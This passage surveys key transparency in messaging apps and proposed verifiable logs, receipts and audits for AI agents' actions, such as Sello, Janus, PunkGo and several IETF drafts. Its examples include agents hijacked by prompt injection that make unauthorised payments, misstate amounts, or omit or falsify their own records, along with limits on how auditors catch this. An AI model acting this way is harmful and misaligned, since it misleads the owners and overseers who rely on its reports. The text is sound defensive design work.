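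Signal has the strictest rule on auditors of the three systems. Trail of Bits (2026) reports that the app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, so one honest auditor is enough to expose a split view. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing program from scratch, which makes it less likely that all three share the same bug, and it receives no payment for the work. Because the signatures may be up to seven days old, a malicious server could keep up a split view for a week before the app warned people.

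An IETF working group called KEYTRANS is trying to standardise key transparency. In spring 2026 the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)* listed the group's architecture document as agreed and awaiting its final write-up. The protocol reached its sixth numbered revision on 2 November 2026 and was still a working draft. Signal built its system on an earlier version of the protocol.

*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) also describes how a service could do all the cryptography correctly and still fail to protect its users. For example, people might look each other up by username while the directory lists keys under internal account numbers. The server then has to translate "alice" into a number before each lookup. If nothing checks that translation, the server can return the number of an account it controls, and every proof for that account's key will be valid. McMillion considers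 this no better than having no key transparency. To prevent it, the directory has to either list keys under the names that users see or also record which account each name leads to.

### Warnings that people may not understand

One of Apple's design requirements was that "warnings must be rare and accurate". Apple criticised Signal's older system, which warned people that their "safety number" with a contact had changed whenever the contact set up a new phone without transferring the account, even if they had never compared the number. Nearly all such changes are harmless, so people have little reason to act on a warning.

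Signal's new warning has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't distinguish a possible attack from a routine fault. According to Trail of Bits, if the app finds a key in Alice's entry that isn't hers, or can't verify the log, it tells her that "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device". Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists several routine reasons the feature can be unavailable, including a wrong clock setting and a contact's new phone number, and states that a missing or changing status "does not indicate a compromised chat". This advice is sensible in the great majority of cases, but Alice might see the same message during a real attack, and nothing in it would prompt her to tell Bob. None of the three companies' announcements reports a test of how users respond.

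Even a clear warning would leave Bob in doubt because, as Yen writes, a false key looks the same to Bob as a legitimate change, which is far more common. The auditors can't help, because a false key passes all their checks if the company adds it in the proper way. Bob has to ask Alice over some other channel whether she changed her key. If someone has taken over her whole account, the directory will correctly show the key that the account now uses, and Bob's check will succeed.

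The kind of attack determines what Alice could prove to a journalist or a court. If the company signed two conflicting trees, the signatures prove it, and anyone can verify them. If it added a false key to a single consistent tree, she can prove only that it added the key. The company can reply that she requested the key, perhaps because she had lost her phone. Melara and colleagues concede that this dispute can't be settled for ordinary users, since only Alice knows that she made no such request, and the company can't prove that she did. They expected the risk of public complaints to deter a company that cares about its reputation, but not one willing to attack its users openly.

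CONIKS also offered a stricter option, under which Alice's old key had to sign each new one. Other people's apps would then reject a false key, and the company could no longer claim that she had asked for an unsigned change. But if Alice lost her only phone, and the old key with it, she could never use her name on the service again. Most people lose or replace a phone eventually, so the weaker rule was the default.

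## Proposed public logs for AI agents

Unlike a certificate log, which contains the certificates that browsers accept, a log of AI agents' actions can contain only descriptions, because actions such as making a payment or deleting a file happen outside the log. The log's value therefore depends first on who writes the descriptions.

Suppose Mira owns a shop and uses an AI agent to pay her suppliers. A software company, the operator, runs the agent, which pays through her bank's online service. One day the agent reads an invoice containing hidden instructions and sends €9,000 to a stranger. (Engineers call such an attack prompt injection.) Mira wants to know what happened, and the record could come from several places:

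| Who writes the record | Could a hijacked agent falsify it? | Could a dishonest operator? | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes | Yes | Whatever the agent leaves out |
| A gateway that the operator runs | Only by breaking into the gateway | Yes | Requests that take another route |
| A program on the owner's machine | Yes, if the program relies on the agent's account | The owner is usually the operator | Actions that the agent doesn't report |
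| The service that the agent calls | No | Only with the service's help | Actions that don't involve the service |

Today's commercial monitoring tools rely on the agent's own reports or on equipment that the operator controls. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that when an agent reports on itself, the code that misbehaves also writes the record.

### Receipts from the service

Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the bank would write the record:

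1. The organisation that issues the agent's access token puts Mira's public encryption key in the token and signs it.
2. The agent sends the token to the bank with its payment request. The bank checks the token's signature, then makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt that gives the type of action, the result and the time, with hashes of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the key from the token, so that only Mira can read it, and signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
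5. It sends the signed receipt to a public log named in the token. The log returns an inclusion proof, and independent witnesses cosign the log's checkpoints.

Mira later hashes the token and queries the log for every receipt labelled with that hash. For each one, her software checks the inclusion proof, finds the bank's public key in a registry, checks the bank's signature and decrypts the receipt.

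The operator can't forge a receipt without the bank's private key. It also can't replace Mira's encryption key with its own, because that would invalidate the token's signature. This protection fails if the operator controls the organisation that issues the tokens. If somebody steals the bank's signing key, Mira rejects any receipt that entered the log after the bank revoked the key. Sello uses the time recorded in the log for this check, because a thief could write any date in the receipt. Forged receipts logged before the revocation still pass.

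Outsiders can't read the receipts, but they can see which service signed each one. Anyone who holds the token can also find all the receipts labelled with the token's hash, and so learn which services the agent used.

Figuera acknowledges that if the agent deletes Mira's files from the operator's server without calling a participating service, nobody issues a receipt, and Mira can't distinguish this from a day when the agent did nothing. Figuera suggests having certain services issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a missing one would look suspicious, but the operator could block those too. Figuera also acknowledges that a bank colluding with the operator could sign a false receipt. Mira might notice that other services involved in the same transaction had no matching receipts, but nothing guarantees that she would.

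As with certificates, a log's operator could leave some of Mira's receipts out of her search results. She could protect herself by downloading the entire log or by having services send receipts to several logs. Even with an honest operator, she may not be able to search for her receipts at present, because Sello's reference log, Rekor, doesn't index the field that holds the token's hash. Rekor's newer version has no search index.

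Even with a complete set of receipts, Mira might not be able to tell how much the agent paid. The standard receipt contains only a hash of the request, so she would need the original request unless the bank chose to add the amount to the receipt.

The most basic problem is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that Sello had no adoption. CAs also had little reason to log certificates until browsers began to require it.

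Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, also propose a signature from the receiving side. Their system combines the sender's signature, the log's proof, a witness's cosignature and the receiver's signed receipt into one bundle that a reviewer can check offline. They don't accept a log entry as proof of delivery, since a sender could log a message without delivering it. Their prototype accepted 1,200 valid bundles from 300 invented healthcare cases and rejected all 17 faulty ones in a separate test. The same people administered the log and the witness, so the witness wasn't independent.

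### Records that the operator or the owner keeps

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves recording to the operator but aims to prevent anyone from rewriting the record later. The software records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It groups these records into Merkle trees and publishes a 32-byte hash for each tree on a public blockchain. Someone who later takes over the operator's computer can't alter the older records without contradicting those hashes, but can add false new records. The software also doesn't try to ensure that every action reaches it.

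They consider a blockchain useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed whose log to trust. If the parties did agree, a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

Other designs have a gateway sign the records. Examples in Figuera's survey include the internet draft AgentROA and a product from Attested Intelligence. A hijacked agent can't sign for the gateway, so an honest operator can learn what the agent requested. But Mira still has to trust the operator, because the operator controls the gateway.

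*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own computer. Zhang's program, PunkGo, checks whether the agent may act on a given file or other target, holds some requests for a person's approval, and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. PunkGo doesn't carry out the action. The agent runs commands itself and then reports the results, and PunkGo checks only that each report has the right format.

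Zhang compares this to certificate logs, which also accept a CA's claim without checking whether it is true. The comparison is only partly right, because a browser rejects a certificate that differs from the one the log signed for, whereas an agent can report an action other than the one it took.

PunkGo also doesn't log requests that it refuses, so an agent's attempts to reach forbidden files aren't recorded. In one test, Zhang edited a stored record directly, and its inclusion proof no longer matched the original top hash. This check only helps someone who has kept the original hash. A person with full control of the computer could edit the database and rebuild the whole tree, and PunkGo doesn't yet send its checkpoints to anyone outside who could notice the change.

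### Evidence before the action

A system that acts first and records afterwards can fail in between. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent at once and log the receipt in the background, so a crash at the wrong moment could leave a payment without a receipt. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, reverses the order. A payment by Mira's agent would go like this:

1. The agent declares the payment and its amount.
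2. Janus applies the operator's rules. If the rules require it, Janus also waits for an answer from a person or a checking program.
3. It saves the proposal, the answers and the decision in a signed log.
4. Only then does it release the payment.

An auditor with the log and one public key can recalculate every decision without rerunning the AI model. Arslan tested the order by killing the program at every step of 13 scenarios, 144 times in all, and each task resumed and reached the correct outcome. In a separate 72-hour test, he killed the log-writing program 81,033 times without damaging the log.

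Janus can hold back a payment only if the agent's requests pass through its proxy. Programs that use its software library instead make the payment themselves once Janus allows it, and could ignore a refusal.

Arslan used the library for an experiment with 50 invented loan applications and a lending limit of €5,000. When the AI model's instructions mentioned the limit, it approved no loan above it, so Janus made no difference. When only Janus's rules contained the limit, the model approved six loans above it. An ordinary agent working from the same model outputs paid all six, but Janus refused them. Arslan acknowledges that a three-line check in the ordinary agent would have stopped them too. Janus also produced a signed record of why it had refused each loan.

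The check also relies on the amount the agent declares. An instruction hidden in one application led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000. When Arslan replaced the model's approval step with one that approved everything, Janus paid the €4,000.

While designing the experiment, Arslan found a more serious fault. After a person approved a payment of 100, the agent could change the amount to 1,000,000 and keep the approval. The log recorded both amounts, but the audit found nothing wrong because it checked each decision separately, and each was valid. Arslan fixed the fault and then had to block five ways of bypassing the fix.

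Janus has no witnesses, so whoever holds the log's signing key could write a different but consistent history, and Mira would have to trust the operator not to. Janus does more than Sello to ensure that a record exists, but less to keep the record out of the operator's control.

### SCITT and the individual drafts

Several of the agent proposals build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general design for transparency logs that the IETF published as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes an issuer who signs a statement about a product. A transparency service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a signed proof. In a certificate log, the CA is the issuer and the certificate is the statement. SCITT calls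 the log's proof a receipt, whereas a Sello receipt is the service's account of an action.

The transparency service doesn't have to interpret the statement, which the issuer may even encrypt. This makes SCITT easy to adapt to agents, but the log's proof doesn't verify the content. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't prevent dishonesty. All their examples concern software supply chains.

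The agent versions are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit. The IETF has not endorsed them, and they are not standards, even if they build on one. Each version of a draft expires after six months at most.

The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have an agent's operator sign a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a decision that affects somebody's rights. An independent custodian would keep the log. Each record has a number and includes a hash that depends on the previous record, so the custodian would notice if record 7 were missing. But if the operator never recorded a payment, the numbering would have no gap. This version of the draft expired on 15 October 2026.

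**AGTP-LOG.** *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes a "governance platform" that registers agents, runs the log and signs its entries. The required entries cover only an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation, so Mira's payment wouldn't appear. Hood emphasises that an agent can't forge its own record, but the platform could, and the draft leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. The instructions for registering an agent are also circular. The log entry must contain the agent's identifier, a hash of its founding document, but the platform calculates that hash only after adding the log's proof to the document. This version of the draft expired on 27 November.

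*The Agent Record* (2026) gives each agent its own log at a registry, which signs a checkpoint every five minutes for witnesses to cosign. An agent can log a hash of its stored memory and check later that the memory hasn't changed, though the hash doesn't show that the memory was true. The checking software returns "witnessed" only if it has a cosignature from a witness the user chose in advance. Otherwise it reports that the record is consistent but unwitnessed, that all the keys came with the record, or that a check failed.

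Reviewers found serious faults in the first version of this software. In some cases it checked a signature with a key supplied in the record, so a forger could include a matching key. It also accepted forged proofs for logs with more than about four billion entries.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes collecting records from the user, the agent and the service, and linking them with a shared identifier. An auditor could then compare Mira's instruction with what the agent reported and what the bank received. A hijacked agent could misreport the payment, but its record would contradict the bank's. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that an agent's record of its own actions can't stop somebody from later denying what happened.

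Among the other drafts, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) proposes another record for each action, and *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) covers requests between agents of different organisations. Slides from the IETF group's meeting in July 2026 describe a test in which seven parties tried to make their formats work together. They calculated matching hashes for several records, but each had defined its own way of turning a record into bytes. One mismatch arose because one party hashed an identifier's raw bytes and another hashed its written-out form. The presenter proposed a common method and suggested leaving the meaning of agent records to a separate working group, which didn't yet exist.

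### Logging promises

An agent or its operator can also log a commitment, meaning a signed promise about future conduct. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes a protocol called TrustTrack that would do this:

1. The agent receives a lasting identity with its own keys.
2. Before it starts work, it signs a machine-readable policy, such as "never pay a new supplier more than €1,000", and publishes the policy's hash on a blockchain.
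3. It signs a log entry for each action, with the details, the time and the policy's hash.
4. An auditor compares the entries with the policy.

Because the hash is public before the agent acts, the operator can't secretly raise the limit to €10,000 after the payment to the stranger. An auditor can easily compare the payment with a numerical limit, but would have little to compare it with if the operator had promised to act "responsibly" instead.

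Step 3 is the weak point because the agent reports on itself. A hijacked agent could omit the payment or enter it as €900, and it would then appear in the log to have kept its promise. A Sello receipt would be more independent, but Mira would need the original request or an amount supplied by the bank. Li calls the work a "vision proposal and protocol blueprint" and describes possible uses in medicine and law, but reports no tests.

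Other proposals treat promises differently. Hood's AGTP-LOG excludes declarations made before an action. Emirdag's record must include a list of applicable policies, which may be empty, and can also include the owner's limits on price or merchant. Janus adds the rules in force when a task begins to the task's record and checks each proposed action against them. Of the tested systems, Janus comes closest to comparing conduct with an earlier promise, but the rules are the operator's own and Janus doesn't publish them.

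### Costs, tests and users

The measured costs are small. The times below are medians.

| System | Time per action | Data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sello | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to verify it | 467 bytes per signed receipt | Laptop with a simulated log |
| PunkGo | About 1.3 ms | 448-byte inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries | Desktop computer, one action at a time |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 ms | 512 bytes per event | Artificial workloads |
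| Janus | 5.4 ms, or 13.5 ms with eight tasks at once and a fuller log | About 490 bytes per log record | Laptop, including the decision and saving the record |

The systems do different amounts of work, so the figures don't show which is fastest. Sello's figures leave out the time needed to reach a real log. Janus's delay rose to 66 milliseconds with 256 tasks at once, well over Arslan's target of 25 milliseconds. But AI models are slow too, and in the loan experiment the model took more than a second per application.

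Storage could be a bigger expense for a public log. If a million agents each made a thousand calls a day, Sello would produce a billion receipts, or 467 gigabytes, every day. Within two days, the log would have more entries than the largest six-month certificate log has ever received. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by keeping the records private and publishing only hashes. They used transactions on a test blockchain to calculate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

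PunkGo scales poorly because it loads all the tree's hashes each time it adds an entry. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries but gave up because filling it took too long. He considers PunkGo's speed of about 400 actions a second enough for one person's agents.

Almost nobody uses these systems yet. Arslan writes that only he has deployed Janus, and Zhang reports tests of PunkGo but no users. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried their recorder on real activity from a coding agent, but only as an experiment. *The Agent Record* reports a registry in production with more than 600 agents, which its own maintainers run. None of these works reports a log that exposed misconduct by an agent in ordinary use.

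Figuera hopes that regulation, payment systems that settle only when there is a receipt, or customers' willingness to pay for trustworthy services will change this. Several proposals cite the European Union's AI Act, whose logging rule will apply to high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Hood's draft describes the rule as requiring cryptographically verifiable records, but the wording Arslan quotes requires only that systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", which an ordinary private log might satisfy.

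## Which parts of the design would work for agents

A domain's owner can judge a certificate log entry by whether they ordered the certificate. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a design guide supplied with Google's log software, generalises this test. When somebody acts on a signed claim, somebody else must be able to discover if the claim is false. The claim must therefore be falsifiable, and readers must be able to work out what it is from the signed statement alone.

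Entries about agents meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Entry | Who could recognise a wrong one | From what | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation of authority | The owner | Her record of the permissions she gave | Rare, if the permission is exact |
| Commitment that a program can check | Anyone with complete records | The promise and the records | None about the calculation, some about what the promise meant |
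| Commitment in ordinary language | People who apply the same criteria | The promise, the full history and their own judgement | Frequent |
| Single action | The owner | What she asked for | Frequent among outsiders, probably less for the owner |

### What would count as a wrong entry

A delegation is most like a certificate, because the person it names can tell whether it is genuine. If a log entry states that Mira, the shop owner, has authorised an agent to pay her suppliers until December, she knows whether she did. Disputes are more likely when the record of her consent is vague. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. Zhao counts this as a violation because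 the firm's policy requires the server to record an approval naming the recipient and the attachment. Even an approval recorded that way wouldn't show what the person understood when they gave it.

For the second kind of entry, the promise can be a program. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents such programs for rules like "no payment above this amount" and "no email to anyone outside this list". Two people who run the same program on the same records always get the same answer, but the answer may not match what the promise meant. In tests, the programs raised false alarms in 22 of 298 runs. Fifteen happened because the relevant information was only in free text. In one of these, a user asked the agent to email his wife and typed her address into the request, but the address wasn't on the list. The other seven involved rules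 that could be interpreted in more than one way.

Compliance with rules written in ordinary language is harder to check. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people read 120 conversations between customer service agents and simulated customers. Both had the company's policy, yet they agreed in only 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied. After a meeting to align their criteria, they agreed in 74%. Much of that agreement could be chance, since most of their verdicts were "compliant". On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.31.

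Better criteria can help. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) tested rules from European and American regulations. When three annotators received a detailed guide to 35 disputed items, their pairwise agreement on the same scale was between 0.73 and 0.91. However, the annotators had also co-written the paper. An operator would have to log such a guide along with its promise, or it could choose a convenient interpretation after the event.

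An action can be wrong in several ways. The bank can confirm that it made a payment of €9,000, but only Mira can say whether she wanted it. Im's annotators also judged whether the agent had been right to change the customer's data or leave it alone, and they agreed in 75% of conversations. Mira would know her own business better than they knew the customers, but she would have to examine every entry.

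Im's study suggests how Mira could automate some of this. The only input to a simple program was whether each task should change the data, and the program compared that with whether the data had changed. It caught all 11 cases in which the annotators had confirmed a forbidden change. An AI model that read the conversations approved at least 10 of the 11. Mira could get a similar benefit by recording the payments she expects, just as Cloudflare could have used a list of the certificates it had ordered. But the program would accept an expected payment even if the agent sent the wrong amount.

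### A limit of $500 a day

Suppose Mira's agent makes a logged promise to pay a certain paper wholesaler no more than $500 a day. The promise has to define a day, identify the wholesaler and state whether refunds count. Here a day runs from midnight to midnight UTC, and refunds don't count. Suppose also that the bank includes the amount in each receipt, which Sello's standard format leaves out, and that Mira lets an auditor read the receipts. One day's receipts are:

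| Time | Payment |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | $180 |
| 11:40 | $240 |
| 15:05 | $130 |

The total is $550, so the auditor can prove the breach from the receipts and the promise without asking Mira anything. A single payment of $620 would also prove a breach, even if every other receipt were missing, because further payments could only raise the total. (If refunds did count, a missing refund receipt could make an honest agent look guilty.)

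An auditor can't detect the $550 breach if any one of the three receipts is missing, because the other two add up to at most $420. With only two receipts, the auditor can't distinguish a day with two payments from a day with three. Zhao proves that no reliable method can decide whether an agent kept its promise if the same records fit both a history in which it did and one in which it didn't. Receipts alone can therefore prove a breach, but proving compliance also requires evidence that none are missing. The bank's full list of payments would be enough only if the agent had no other way to pay.

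Detecting other breaches depends on what Mira knows. For example, the agent might pay $300 to the wholesaler and $300 to a differently named firm that Mira recognises as the same business. If the promise lets her approve exceptions, she may have agreed to the extra $50, and an auditor would need a complete record of her approvals to rule that out. The agent would still keep its promise if it spent $480 on paper she doesn't need.

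If receipts were numbered, as Emirdag proposes for operators' records, a missing receipt would leave a visible gap, but only once a later receipt had been issued. A hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the previous one, has the same weakness. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain that has lost its newest records still passes every check. A payment through another bank would leave no gap, because it would have no number in the sequence.

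*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 are in both. The second log caught 60% of the actions in the first, so if the logs lose records independently, its 60 actions are probably about 60% of all actions, which makes the total about 100. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

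Theodoro's version uses more evidence than this and gives a range for the total. In a live test where logging programs were repeatedly shut down, the range included the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. Counting the 23 excluded runs as failures would leave the result just short of the target. In a simulation where actions that one log couldn't record were also a fifth more likely to be missing from the others, the range included the true total only 18.7% of the time. A dishonest agent that hid its largest payments could cause this kind of bias. Even a correct estimate wouldn't identify who received the missing $130.

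Mira could enforce this promise more simply by giving the bank the $500 limit and having it refuse the third payment. A log is more useful for promises that no single company can enforce, such as a limit on spending across several banks.

### Proofs and witnesses

The Merkle tree and the witnesses would need no changes, because they handle only hashes. They would stop an operator from altering a limit it had logged, or from showing Mira one limit and the wholesaler another.

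These parts of the design don't make up for a record that the agent's own software never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into logs kept by the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of the 28, while a separate log outside the software flagged them all.

If only two parties might later disagree, they may not need a public log to detect changes to the record. In Hua and colleagues' system, the user receives a signed checkpoint after every recorded action. If the operator later supplies an altered history, it won't match the user's last checkpoint. A public log with witnesses is more useful when an operator makes a promise to thousands of customers, who can't easily compare what it has told them.

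### Who could refuse an unlogged agent

A browser can require a certificate to be logged because the certificate exists before the connection. A delegation also exists before the agent acts, so a bank could require proof that the delegation is in a log and check that proof along with the agent's access token. The bank can't require its own receipt before making a payment, because the receipt doesn't exist yet. The wholesaler could wait for that receipt before shipping the paper, or, as in Janus, a record of the proposed payment could be made before the payment itself.

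Stricter rules will stop legitimate work more often. The *Claimant Model* suggests trusting first and checking later when little is at stake, and checking first when the possible loss is larger. For agents, this might mean requiring a logged delegation for a €9,000 payment but not for a weather forecast.

Payment networks are the closest equivalent to browsers. A few large ones could set a rule for many sellers, and they can refuse a payment before any money moves. Their willingness to impose such a rule probably depends on who bears the loss when an unauthorised agent makes a payment. A network that has to refund those payments would benefit from a reliable record of what each owner authorised. If owners bear the loss, the network has less reason to turn business away. Figuera's idea of paying only the services that issue receipts would give sellers a strong reason to take part, but it doesn't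 explain why payment companies such as Stripe and Skyfire would impose the rule.

Platforms such as marketplaces and email providers could require a logged identity before an agent opens an account. This would help them exclude an operator whose agents send spam. But a platform that acts alone may lose customers to one that accepts every agent, just as browser makers feared losing users if they rejected too many websites. A legal duty to use a public log would remove that disadvantage, but the automatic recording that the EU's AI Act requires would not be enough.

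Agents could also refuse to deal with unlogged agents. Individual owners are unlikely to set up this check, so it would have to be on by default in widely used agent software, just as Go uses its checksum database by default. The check should run in ordinary code, since a hidden instruction might cause an AI model to skip it.

Large customers may have more influence at first. Zhao advises companies that buy agents to ask who writes each record and whether an auditor can obtain it. The firms that issue access tokens could then log delegations for all their customers at once, much as one CA could make thousands of websites comply with Chrome's rule.

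### Readers and penalties

Valsorda describes a log as a way for its operator to stake its reputation in return for time, because people can rely on an entry now and check it later. Somebody still has to check, and Mira has good reason to look for delegations she didn't make. She would probably have few delegations to read. She has equally good reason to check payments, but there would be many more of them. If only she can decrypt the receipts, researchers won't be able to spot problems for her the way Ayer did with Symantec's certificates.

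AI models could read more entries than people can, but Im's results suggest that relying on them is risky. The strongest model tested approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When it also had the company's policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the conversations in which the agent had behaved correctly. Newer models may do better.

Hua and colleagues give users a financial reason to check an operator's records. The operator registers a promise and puts down a deposit. A user who finds a breach files a claim, risking a smaller sum if the claim fails, and an independent verifier runs a program that checks the operator's records. If the program finds a breach, the user gets a fixed payment from the deposit. The user also wins if the operator doesn't produce matching records within three days, so losing or hiding a recorded action costs the operator money. This rule doesn't help if the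 software never recorded the action.

The programs found a breach in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one. They caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one set of tests, but only 16% to 19% of the bad runs in a set of customer service tasks. In those tasks, the agents had usually obtained permission in ordinary conversation, which the programs couldn't interpret. When the researchers made the agents record permissions and similar facts in a fixed format, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%. This is encouraging for operators willing to redesign their agents.

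Paying readers also creates new ways to cheat. A user could trick an agent into breaking its promise and then collect the payment. Hua and colleagues accept this risk, since an agent should resist such tricks anyway. An operator that finds a reliable way to make its agent break a promise could do so in its own sessions and empty the deposit before its customers can claim from it.

Without a deposit, the obvious penalty is to suspend the agent, and Hood's AGTP-LOG would record the suspension. Suspending an agent is a much weaker penalty than distrusting a CA, because a CA can't easily get back into browsers' trust stores under another name, while an operator might register a new agent within minutes. Suspension would therefore have to apply to the operator.

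### A billion receipts a day

Nobody knows how many agents would use such a log. Ten million agents making 100 calls a day would produce a billion of Sello's 467-byte receipts daily, the same number as the million busier agents in the earlier estimate. Those receipts would take up about 170 terabytes a year, not counting proofs and search indexes.

In 2026, after more than a decade, all the certificate logs together held 127.4 billion entries. Agents would produce that many receipts in about four months. Each year's receipts would take up more than three times as much space as Ayer's 51-terabyte database of certificate logs. An average of about 11,600 receipts would arrive each second. The Tuscolo log had trouble with a few hundred entries a second, although it was a cheap log with a badly tuned database.

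A large company could afford to store the log, but Mira would have more trouble reading it. Her agent's 100 receipts total only 47 kilobytes a day, but to be certain that the log's operator hadn't left any out of her search results, she would have to download everyone's receipts. That would fully occupy a 43-megabit-per-second connection all day. A verifiable index could make this unnecessary, if the experimental versions prove reliable at that scale.

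There would be far fewer delegations and commitments to log. If each of the 10 million agents had one new or changed entry a week, a log would grow by 520 million entries a year. At the same size per entry, these would take up about 243 gigabytes, which fits on one inexpensive server. But exact permissions could raise the number again. If Mira had to approve every payment separately, there would be as many delegations as payments. In Zhao's example, one approval can cover several documents for the same recipient, which reduces the number.

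### How much to log

The payment to the stranger is the best argument for logging every action. Mira had authorised the agent, so a log of identities and delegations would have contained only correct entries. A logged spending limit would have helped only if somebody had thought to set one. Figuera argues that owners need to know what their agents did, and that only a party outside the operator's control can tell them reliably. Owners could also check the agent's own account of its actions against the services' receipts.

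Li makes a related argument about work that several organisations share. For example, agents from different law firms might prepare documents for a merger, and one agent might fail to black out confidential information. The firms would need records of each agent's actions to work out who was responsible. Preventive measures probably won't remove the need for such records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects raised 617 security warnings, 269 of them critical.

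The case for a narrower log is that a stranger can't judge an encrypted receipt, and publishing the details would expose Mira's suppliers and prices. Transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* tells designers to decide what would count as a malicious entry and who would check for it, and warns that logging too much may reveal something sensitive. Hood avoids the problem by requiring entries only about an agent's identity and status, and forbidding secrets in the log. Even so, a public list of delegations could reveal which companies work together.

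The parties could still keep evidence of actions left out of the public log, such as Alshammari and Bahsi's offline bundles, in case of a dispute. Zhao recommends that an independent second record contain only the details needed to reach a decision. The bank could send signed receipts directly to Mira, who would show them to an auditor only if something went wrong.

The narrow approach fits the criterion better. A public log suits delegations, which their owners can recognise, and precise promises, which many people may rely on. Most individual actions concern only a few parties, who can keep signed records themselves. The main drawback is that outsiders couldn't spot a pattern across many owners, such as one operator's agents overpaying hundreds of shops, though encrypted receipts in a public log wouldn't reveal that either.

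Hua and colleagues' system already divides the records in roughly this way. It puts fingerprints of the promises and histories on a public blockchain and keeps the full histories in private storage. Its weakness is that the operator's software writes those histories. Receipts from banks and other services would be better evidence, but those services would have to agree to issue them.
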